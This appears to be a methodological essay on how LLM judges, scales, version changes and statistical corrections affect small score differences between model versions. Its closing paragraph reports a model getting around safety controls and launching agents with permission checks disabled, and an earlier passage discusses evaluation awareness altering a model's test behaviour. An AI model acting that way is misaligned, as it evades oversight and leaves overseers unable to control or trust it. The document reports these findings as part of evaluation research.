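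Li and colleagues' students rated everything again on each scale, so the judges were compared with different human ratings each time. The six men among the students agreed with one another less on the 0–10 scale (0.836) than on the 0–5 scale (0.904), so some of the poor result for 0–10 may be due to the human raters. The judges in this study were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) replaced a five-point scale with an arbitrary range from 0.74 to 1.48 and found that more capable judges were generally less affected.

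Neither study settles which scale is best for helpfulness. The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' result for MT-Bench, where the 0–10 scale agreed best with people, but the correlation was only 0.570 and the comparison used only 25 items. The judges' ratings also depended more on the scale when the questions were more open-ended. When the same judge rated the same answers on all three scales, the average correlation between scales was lowest for MT-Bench, at 0.740, compared with 0.949 for ToxiGen, a set of sentences rated for toxicity.

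### Changing the judge

A developer can use the same scale for years but probably can't keep the same judge that long. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI models grade 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English school essays three times each. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting data, which limits the room to pick convenient results afterwards.

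The judges differed greatly in severity. On the Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Correlation with the human scores wouldn't have revealed this, because it ignores whether a judge is harsh or lenient. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33%. Part of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people, but in a fairer comparison the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times the people's.

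The study also included five changes of judge version or generation. All five shifted the average score by more than chance could explain:

| Old judge | New judge | Shift (0–1,000) | Equivalent on a 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 | +0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 | −1.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 | −0.17 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +1.13 |
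| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.64 |

Even the smallest shift is larger than the helpfulness loss in the worked example. A developer who graded the old version with Opus 4.5 and the new one with Opus 4.6 could report a loss of 0.17 points even if the two versions were identical.

Subtracting the shift doesn't fully solve this, because severity can vary with quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to people. Another set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* describes a more extreme case, in which a judge of research proposals changed from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. After the switch, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new version also gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so adjusting the average could not recover the distinctions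 it no longer made.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call the underlying problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. When a new judge produces different results, it may be more accurate or biased in a different way, or the software may be reading its replies differently, and the scores alone don't show which. Newer or larger judges aren't reliably better. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in two series, across four datasets, only two showed a clear gain in accuracy, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets.

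Three of those four datasets consisted of pairwise comparisons. Giving up rating scales therefore doesn't remove the need to keep the judge fixed.

### Asking which answer is better

Pairwise comparison avoids most of the other problems. The judge doesn't have to decide what an 8 means, uneven steps between scores don't matter, and the judge can still pick the better of two excellent answers.

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand tested how much this helps. Four judges compared twelve systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts, judging every pair twice in each order. For the eleven systems with complete data, the reliability that a single judge could approach with unlimited prompts was 0.986, up from 0.600 to 0.792 when the panel of nine gave scores from 0 to 5. The four judges disagreed very little about which systems were better. The test covered only eleven systems, and they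 ranged from weak 2023 models to much newer ones, a spread that makes high reliability easier to reach. But without the 2023 models, the figure was still at least 0.954.

Comparisons have a weakness too, because the order of the answers affects the verdict. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Anand also collected 53 improvements in win rate from published papers, and their median was 7.0 points, smaller than the 8.6-point effect of order. Only about 16% of the papers in the wider audit controlled for order.

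Suppose the developer in the worked example always shows the new version's answer first. If an answer's win rate is 8.6 points higher when it is shown first than when it is shown second, this adds about 4.3 points to the win rate the developer would get by using both orders equally. A new version that people and judges like slightly less, with a true win rate of 49%, would appear to win 53% of the time.

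Strong judges show smaller order effects, but still have them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. In Yang and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference. Applying the same correction for going first to every judge would therefore make some worse. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results is safer.

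Balancing the order removes this bias but not the noise. Anand estimates that, with both orders and one judge, two systems' win rates must differ by 10.1 points to be distinguishable on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and by 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2's 805. At those prompt counts, 37 of the 53 published gains were too small to detect with one judge, and 27 were too small with two. These thresholds come from Anand's own prompts and opponent, so they apply only roughly to other people's results. They are high mainly because each prompt yields only a win or a loss, and a few hundred such results don't give a very precise estimate of the win rate.

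Verdicts on close pairs are also unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the two judges went against their own majority verdicts 13.6% of the time on average, but the rate was 2.9% on 14 of the 29 questions and 23.6% on the other 15. Across all the questions, it took 11 repeats for the majority to match the 50-repeat result 95% of the time. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so most evaluations should have fewer reversals, but answers from two versions of one model may well be about as close. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

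A more basic objection is that choosing a winner hides how large the difference is. When the same two judges scored the answers separately, the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, and neither judge showed a significant overall difference between the two sets of answers, yet both still picked winners. A win for slightly smoother wording counts as much as a win for a correct dose of medicine over a dangerous one. This matters most for harmlessness, where a developer needs to know how bad the worse answer was.

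One possible compromise is to show the judge both answers and have it score each. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural answers sound in 47 languages, found that judges shown both answers together were up to 18 percentage points more accurate at predicting which one people preferred than judges that scored them separately. The judge still gives scores, so they show the size of the gap. However, this method also calls for caution, because Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive or flattering style sways side-by-side verdicts more than separate scores.

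Comparisons aren't always better than scores, either. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference in how well the two methods agreed with people. Many of its judges gave every reply the same score, which made their scores useless for ranking. When a judge did vary its scores, they could be clearly better than its comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 72B, chance-corrected agreement with people on coherence was 0.353 from scores and 0.245 from comparisons.

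### What a better rubric can do

The strongest evidence in favour of rating scales also comes from Anand. The low reliabilities for MT-Bench came from a general rubric that Anand applied to every set of prompts. With MT-Bench's own instructions, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding, three judges could reach a reliability of 0.8 on 30 prompts, compared with 18 judges under the general rubric. Anand tested both rubrics on the same 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges, so the difference comes from the rubric and its accompanying material. However, the instructions, scale and reference answers all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which helped most.

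The gain is less impressive in points. For one judge and 30 prompts, the minimum detectable difference fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on a 0–5 scale. Reliability rose so much because MT-Bench's method spread the systems further apart, which also makes a given improvement in quality worth more points. Anand's reliabilities, 0.483 and 0.685, imply that the minimum detectable difference fell from 2.9 to 1.9 standard deviations of the systems' true scores. That is a substantial improvement from a better prompt, but still far from enough to confirm a change of a tenth of a point.

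Rankings are also steadier than scores. A judge that gives an answer an 8 under one prompt and a 7 under another may still rank the same answers highest. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, switching between three prompts changed the GPT-OSS judges' scores, but the rankings of the answers had correlations above 0.9. Each score was an average of 64 gradings, so a single grading would be less stable.

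The critics are still right that a score of 8 only has meaning for a particular judge, rubric and scale, so a difference of a tenth of a point can't be interpreted if any of these changed between measurements. If all three stayed fixed, the instability of rating scales is not by itself a reason to ignore the difference.

### Holding a scale steady

The developer can start by describing every score the judge is likely to use. If most answers get between 7 and 10, those scores need the most careful descriptions. An 8 might mean that the answer does everything the user asked but leaves out something useful, and a 9 might mean that it leaves out nothing useful. Fixed example answers for each score make the descriptions more concrete.

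Vaugrante and Hagendorff's most detailed prompts did both and also told the judge to reason step by step. In the toxicity task, these prompts raised agreement with people from 0.910 to 0.941 and lowered the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points, mainly by clearing up the confusion over the −3 to 3 scale. They made almost no difference in the sentiment task, where agreement was already 0.96. Scale anchors therefore seem to help most when the numbers are ambiguous, as they are in a prompt that asks only for a helpfulness score from 1 to 10.

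Rewriting the rubric can also change how strict the judge is. In a separate task, the same judges marked answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong. Wrong answers marked as right made up 81.3% of their mistakes with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a detailed one, though overall accuracy barely changed. A developer should settle the rubric before grading the first version and use the same one for every later version.

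The judge needs to stay the same too, so the study should request a specific dated version of the model. Several of the model names in Sunkavalli's study were aliases, which a provider can redirect to a different model without notice. Even a dated version can become unavailable. The provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. The settings and the software that reads the judge's replies should also stay fixed. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A.

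The developer can catch unannounced changes to the judge by having it regularly regrade a set of saved answers. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Detecting a shift of 0.10 on a 1–10 scale with 80% power would take roughly 140 to 690 saved answers, if two versions of a judge disagree about as much as Sunkavalli's did.

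When the judge changes, the new judge should regrade the old model's answers. Suppose the old model scored 8.10 for helpfulness, the provider then replaced the judge, and the new model scored 8.00. The developer has the new judge grade the old model's 400 saved answers, and they average 7.97. Under the same judge, the new model therefore scored 0.03 higher, and the apparent drop of 0.10 came from the new judge being harsher. Regrading takes 400 judge calls and no new answers from the old model, which the developer may have already retired.

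Regrading makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't establish how much a point on the new judge's scale matters to people. Sunkavalli found that 100 essays with human scores were enough to remove the average shift between two versions of a judge, although the judges' scores for individual essays still differed from people's. In the worked example, the smallest important loss of 0.4 points came from calibrating the old judge against people's preferences. Before using that threshold with a new judge, the developer would have to collect new preferences, or at least have the new judge regrade the answers from the original calibration.

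## Whether a judge's errors cancel when two versions of a model are compared

The worked example needed five judges because any single judge might favour one version over the other. A developer could object that a judge is unlikely to do this when both versions come from the same model. If the judge makes the same mistakes on both, they cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other, so a small difference can be trustworthy.

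The objection fails if training changed something that the judge scores differently than people would. For example, if the judge takes half a point off for an opening warning and safety training added one to 20% of the helpfulness answers, the new version loses 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 points, which is the whole reported loss. That loss is real if the warnings make the answers half a point worse for users, and a judge error if users don't mind them.

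### Length, hedging and refusals

Safety training can make answers longer, add caveats and turn some answers into refusals. Length is the best-studied of these changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defined verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate than shorter ones. In the paper's experiment, every judge sometimes preferred answers padded with repetitive lists to the originals, though GPT-4 did so much less often than the others.

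Current judges differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better answer of a pair and told the judges to ignore length. All five LLM judges from 2026 turned against the padded answer more often than chance would explain, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred longer answers, Claude leaned towards shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, but it used one rubric and one measure of length, and it warns against generalising.

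All three studies used pairwise comparisons. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also studied pointwise scores, and compared six judges with human raters. All six gave longer answers lower scores than people did. If the new version in the worked example writes longer answers, a judge with this bias could score it as less helpful when users would not. The six judges' biases overlapped considerably, so averaging their scores would not have removed the problem. The researchers found no significant gap between judges and people on technical questions, although that sample was smaller.

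Refusals are easier to judge than caveats. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused, with a kappa of 0.98 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.75 to 0.80 on whether the model had added a disclaimer. The judges agreed only coarsely on quality, and the researchers dropped that measure. These results suggest that the choice of judge matters little for counting refusals and more for scoring a hedged answer, though agreement doesn't prove that the judges were right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of harmfulness lose accuracy on kinds of input unlike those used to validate them.

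### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges' rankings would predict, but the size of the effect varied about ninefold. The effect also depended on the measure. The judge Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, yet scored them 0.75 points lower on a 0–5 scale than other judges did. This is possible if Terra generally scores harshly.

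Some apparent self-preference only reflects answer quality, since a strong model's answers deserve high marks from every judge, including itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after allowing for quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more often than an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

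Self-preference should mostly cancel between two versions of one model, because the judge is about equally related to both. A likely exception is when the developer trained the new version using scores from the same judge, since this could bring its style closer to the judge's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, as well as their own output. The new version could then benefit from a bias that barely affected the old one.

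### The arithmetic for yes-or-no verdicts

Whether errors cancel is easiest to work out when the judge only accepts or rejects each answer. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe this case with three quantities:

- the true rate, θ, is the share of answers that people would accept
- sensitivity, q₁, is the share of those acceptable answers that the judge accepts
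- specificity, q₀, is the share of unacceptable answers that the judge rejects

The naive estimate, p, is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. With a large sample, it equals the acceptable answers that the judge passes plus the unacceptable ones that it passes by mistake:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

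θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both versions, subtracting one naive estimate from the other gives

p(new) − p(old) = J × (θ(new) − θ(old))

Two equally good versions then get equal judged rates, and as long as J is above zero, the better version is always judged better. But the errors don't cancel completely, because they shrink the gap: with a J of 0.70, a true gap of 5 percentage points appears as 3.5. Shared errors are therefore a reason to take a small judged difference more seriously.

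The result changes when the error rates differ. Suppose people would accept 80% of the answers from each version, but the judge is stricter with the new version's cautious style. It rejects more of the new version's good answers and also more of its bad ones:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85% |
| Specificity | 80% | 85% |
| Judged rate | 76% | 71% |
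| Corrected with its own error rates | 80% | 80% |
| Corrected with the old version's error rates | 80% | 73% |

Suppose 80% of each version's responses are good. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good responses and 20% of its bad ones, but 85% and 15% of the new version's. The judged rate is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 76% for the old version and 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% for the new one, a false loss of 5 points. Correcting each version with its own error rates removes this loss. Applying the old version's rates to both increases it to about 7 points, because the correction divides the gap by 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

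The developer can learn these error rates only by having people label some of the answers. With 200 labels per version, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected difference a 95% interval of about ±9.5 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Using only the people's verdicts on those 400 answers would give about ±7.8 points, so the judge in this example is too inaccurate for the correction to be worthwhile. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, but found that GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

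### Sharing one correction between models

Because human labels are expensive, a developer might measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new version of the model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the true rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they change.

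In Fiedler's simulations, the true gap between two models was 5 percentage points. In one set, J was 0.3 for the first model, and Fiedler gradually raised it for the second. By the time it reached 0.6, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected rates, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Estimates calibrated separately on each model stayed comparatively stable.

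Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. In biology, Gemma was right more often, by 4.8 percentage points, but most estimates showed it behind:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
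| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected gap between Qwen and Gemma had the wrong sign because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models made the mistake much larger. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but their intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, restored the correct sign but overstated the lead about threefold.

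Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been correct. Fiedler used the correctness of the final answer as the ground truth, so a judge was counted as wrong if it rejected a response for poor reasoning that had reached the right answer by luck. This might affect one model more than the other.

The mathematics questions are closer to the worked example because the two models were almost tied, with a true gap of 0.3 points. Gemma trailed by 4.6 and 3.8 points in the uncorrected results under the two judges, and the shared correction widened these gaps to 8.9 and 5.7. All four results were statistically significant. PPI++ came within about 1.2 points of the true gap. Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before sharing a correction, but neither judge showed a clear difference here. A false gap also appears in the worked example even though J is 0.70 for both versions,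 so a developer should compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large judged the two models to be 72% and 70% accurate, when their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. Yet the judged gap of 2.5 points was almost the same as the true gap of 2.6. If the judge had had the same error rates on both models, its J of about 0.16 would have shrunk the gap to less than half a point. A judge that gets one comparison right by luck could easily get the next one wrong.

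The worse model comes out ahead when the errors in the two estimates favour it by more than the true gap between the models (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*). In that paper's partly simulated benchmark of four agents, applying the same correction to every agent never produced the right ranking in 250 attempts, while random human audits of each agent kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

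Repeated grading may not correct a judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts a certain good answer only 40% of the time. A majority vote of three independent verdicts would accept it about 35% of the time, so voting makes this error more common.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. It works for scores from 1 to 10 as well as for yes-or-no verdicts, and the developer follows the same steps for each version:

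1. The judge grades all of the version's answers, and the developer averages the grades.
2. People grade a random sample of the same answers.
3. For each sampled answer, the developer subtracts the judge's grade from the human grade, then averages these differences.
4. The developer adds that average to the judge's average from step 1.

Suppose the judge gives the old version 8.10 for helpfulness, and people grade the sampled answers 0.30 points lower than the judge does, so the corrected score is 7.80. If the judge gives the new version 8.00 and people grade its sampled answers 0.20 points lower, its corrected score is also 7.80. The reported loss of 0.10 came entirely from the difference in the judge's errors on the two versions.

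PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that determines how much the judge contributes:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1, this method is the same as the four steps. If the judge's grades are only weakly correlated with the human grades, the method sets λ close to 0 and relies on the human average. Using a bad judge therefore wastes effort, but the method does not magnify errors the way the Rogan–Gladen correction does when J is small.

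Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test set. This bias is a serious problem for a developer who reuses old labels. It matters less if people grade a fresh random sample from each version, which Fiedler's results suggest is the safer choice when comparing models.

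### Testing whether a judge favours one version

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute offer a way to test for a judge-by-model interaction during an ordinary evaluation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score from 1 to 10 as a reading from a hidden continuous scale, divided by cut-off points that need not be evenly spaced. An answer's expected position on that scale is

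position = overall average + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

The grader can be a person or an AI judge, and the last term is the judge-by-model interaction. The analyst fits the equation with and without that term to see which version explains the scores better, then checks the term's size and uncertainty.

Dubois and colleagues give an example in which a human expert and two AI judges score two models, and each AI judge appears to favour the model from its own family. The uncertainty ranges for one judge's treatment of the two models partly overlap, so they call for more data before drawing a firm conclusion. All their examples use simulated data to show how to carry out the analysis, so they don't measure how often real judges favour models from their own family.

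To use the method in the worked example, the developer would compare the change that the judge sees with the change that people see:

difference in error = (judge's new − judge's old) − (people's new − people's old)

Without human grades, the analysis can show that two judges disagree about the new version but not which of them is wrong.

The framework can also include answer length, to test whether length explains the disagreement. But removing the whole effect of length from the scores would be a mistake if people value some of the extra detail. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections should target the gap between judges and people, because removing a preference they share could widen that gap.

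### How much related versions share

The best argument for trusting small differences is that two checkpoints of one model have far more in common than Gemma and Qwen. They often give similar answers in a similar style, so the effect of that style on a judge's scores should mostly cancel. Likewise, Kocmi and colleagues found that machine translation metrics compared two systems much more reliably when one was an improved version of the other. Anand's large estimates of judge-by-model interaction come mainly from unrelated models, so they may well overstate the error between two checkpoints.

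The result for harmlessness depends on how much they overstate it. With 400 prompts and one judge, the gain of 0.20 is significant if the judge's errors on the two versions typically differ by less than about 0.06 points. The worked example assumed an interaction of 0.15 for each version, which gives a typical difference of 0.21, more than three times that limit.

Shared origins don't guarantee that errors cancel, however. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then varied only the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with an AI judge, marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. Its overall accuracy looked good, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1 against a separate AI rater. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms.)

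One follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, and another neutrally asked it to reconsider. The scorer found 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims after the confident prompt, but the rater found only 2.3 points more, a difference that could easily be chance. The scorer overstated the effect by 7.0 points (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8), even though the same models answered the same questions under both prompts. In two other comparisons the scorer got the direction right, and in one of those its error was only 0.3 points. The reference grades came from another AI model, so some of the error may be the rater's.

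Crayton's result suggests that whether a judge's errors cancel depends more on what changed between the models than on how closely related they are. A checkpoint with slightly better arithmetic probably gives a judge few new features to react to. Safety training deliberately changes how a model refuses, hedges and explains, and judges may react to these changes differently than people do. The developer therefore has less reason to expect errors to cancel after safety training than after most other updates.

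Fiedler, Crayton, and Ameur and colleagues did not test successive checkpoints of one model. To settle the question, researchers would need many pairs of checkpoints from before and after safety training. People and several AI judges would grade the same answers without knowing which version wrote them. For each pair, researchers would subtract the change in people's scores from the change in each judge's scores. If the differences stayed close to zero, the judge's errors would cancel in practice. If they grew with the change in answer length or the number of added caveats, developers would know which updates need human checks.

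Such a study would be expensive. If the difference between the judge's and people's score changes varies across prompts with an SD of 1.5 points, detecting a bias of 0.10 with 80% power requires about 1,800 prompts and 3,500 human grades for each pair of checkpoints.

A developer can do a cheaper check first by adding the new version's usual warning to a few hundred of the old version's answers and having the judge grade them with and without it. If the scores barely move, the warning did not cause the helpfulness loss. If they fall by half a point, people need to grade some of the same pairs to show whether users would mark answers down for the warning as much as the judge does.

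## Whether a small average change can hide large changes in a few answers

Even if a judge treats both versions alike, the average doesn't show which answers changed. If the average falls by 0.10 over 400 prompts, the answers lose 40 points in total. Each answer could be 0.1 points worse, which no user would notice. Or eight answers could be 5 points worse while the other 392 are as good as before, perhaps because the new version refuses to discuss drug doses. The developer can reasonably do nothing in the first case, but in the second, one prompt in fifty gets a far worse answer, and the developer should find out what the eight have in common.

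The confidence interval can't distinguish the two cases either, because answers to the same prompt also vary for many unrelated reasons. The table gives two invented sets of 400 changes. Both have an average of −0.10 and an SD of 1.6, so both have a confidence interval from −0.26 to +0.06.

| Change in helpfulness | Loss spread over many answers | Loss concentrated in eight answers |
|---|---|---|
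| −5 | 0 | 8 |
| −3 | 32 | 20 |
| −2 | 42 | 38 |
| −1 | 92 | 80 |
| 0 | 96 | 116 |
| +1 | 72 | 80 |
| +2 | 38 | 38 |
| +3 | 28 | 20 |

In the last column, the rises and falls of one to three points cancel out exactly, so the eight large falls account for the whole loss.

### Thresholds for one patient and for a group

Clinical researchers often judge the difference between two groups' averages by the smallest change that matters to one patient. Suppose that change is a gain of 10 points, and a drug raises half the patients' scores by 12 points and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is 6 points, below the threshold, even though half the patients got a benefit they care about. According to *Using MCID for between group comparisons is a methodological mistake* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, this practice leads researchers to dismiss meaningful differences and to overstate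 how similar two treatments are.

Trigg, Ayasse and Coon (2024), in *Conceptualizing meaningful between-group difference in change over time*, used simulated data to compare five viewpoints on what makes a difference between groups meaningful. The first applies the threshold for a meaningful change in one patient to the group, which they found untenable. The next three depend on what share of patients in each group would have to feel that they had meaningfully improved. The last drops the individual threshold and relies on asking the people affected how large a difference between groups they would consider meaningful. Trigg and colleagues found no method clearly right, and they doubt that data can set such a threshold without somebody's judgement.

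The developer could also make the same mistake in the other direction, by applying a threshold for averages to single answers. The smallest important loss of 0.4 points in the worked example came from average gaps between versions, so it applies only to averages. If the developer used it for single answers, the judge's error of 0.6 points would make about 32% of unchanged answers look importantly worse and another 32% look importantly better. A threshold for single answers has to come from people comparing single answers. Suppose these people consider a difference of two points important.

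### Counting the answers that changed by an important amount

In 1998 Gordon Guyatt, who had helped propose the minimal clinically important difference, and his colleagues suggested that trials report the share of patients who improved by an important amount and the share who worsened by that much. Subtracting the second share from the first gives a net effect that doctors can explain to patients.

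With a threshold of two points, 74 answers count as worse and 66 as better when the loss is spread over many answers. When the loss is concentrated in a few, 66 count as worse and 58 as better. The net loss in both cases is eight answers, or 2% of the prompts. That is easier to picture than a tenth of a point, but it doesn't distinguish the harmless case from the worrying one.

The statistician Stephen Senn has long objected to such proportions, partly because they discard information. Here a fall of five points counts the same as a fall of two, and a fall of one isn't counted. Because of this loss, detecting a small shift takes more observations with proportions than with averages. If scores follow a bell curve, it takes about 57% more when the cut-off is in the middle, and even more when the cut-off is nearer either end.

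A cut-off is easier to defend when the rubric gives it a meaning. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's testing. A judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is in a test. A score of 6 or higher required evidence that this recognition had affected something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Because a 6 differs in kind from a 5 here, this share is more informative than an average would be. But Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and the share doesn't show either.

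### Separating real falls from noise

Senn's other objection is that chance variation in these counts can look like differences in how individuals respond. If 60% of patients get relief from one headache after taking a painkiller, the drug might always work for 60% of people, or it might work 60% of the time for everyone. A trial that treats each patient once can't show which is true.

The judge's error can also make unchanged answers appear to change. If the difference between two grades has a typical error of 0.85 points and the errors are bell-shaped, about four of 400 unchanged answers would appear to fall by two points or more, and about four would appear to rise by at least that much. A five-point fall would be almost impossible under these assumptions, but a judge may occasionally produce one by completely misreading an answer.

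The developer can check by having the judge regrade the answers that changed most. Choosing large falls also selects for unlucky grades, so only the new grades should count. The differences in the worked example have a reliability of 0.72, so a measured fall of three points would shrink, on average, to about

−0.10 + 0.72 × (−3 + 0.10) = −2.2 points

Averaging five new grades for each answer would reduce the typical error in the difference from 0.85 to 0.38 points. The developer should regrade the large rises as well as the large drops, because regrading only the drops would correct false losses but not false gains, making the new version look better than it is.

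Regrading addresses only part of Senn's objection, because the model's replies also vary. The new version may have given one bad reply to a prompt that it usually handles well. A developer can check this in minutes by having both versions answer each flagged prompt ten more times, whereas a doctor can rarely repeat a treatment that often on the same patient under the same conditions. If the old version fails once and the new one fails nine times, training has probably changed how the model handles that prompt. If each fails three times, the original drop in score was probably chance.

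### Rare dangerous answers

Averages are a particularly poor guide to harmlessness, where one terrible answer can matter more than hundreds of slightly careless ones. An answer that falls from 9 to 1 lowers the average of 400 by only 0.02 points. The gain of 0.20 in the worked example could consist of 100 answers that each became one point safer and four that each became five points more dangerous:

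(100 × 1 − 4 × 5) / 400 = +0.20

If those four answers contain usable instructions for poisoning someone, a hundred slightly more careful answers elsewhere don't make up for them. A significance test on the four would not help much, because even if the training had made no difference and each large change was equally likely to be for better or worse, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The developer should investigate the four prompts anyway.

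Finding no dangerous answers doesn't prove a model is safe either. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 independent prompts is (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.75%, so a clean result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to one in 134. At that rate, a product that receives a million such requests a day could give about 7,500 dangerous answers. The upper limit on the failure rate after n prompts without a failure is roughly 3 / n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such prompts.

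That calculation also assumes that the prompts resemble real requests and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the limit rises from 0.75% to 0.94%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers average behaviour and rare failures separately. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse overall than Opus 5. Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls and, very rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. Even if each case had lowered a completion's score by nine points on a scale from 1 to 10, the average would have fallen by less than 0.001 points.

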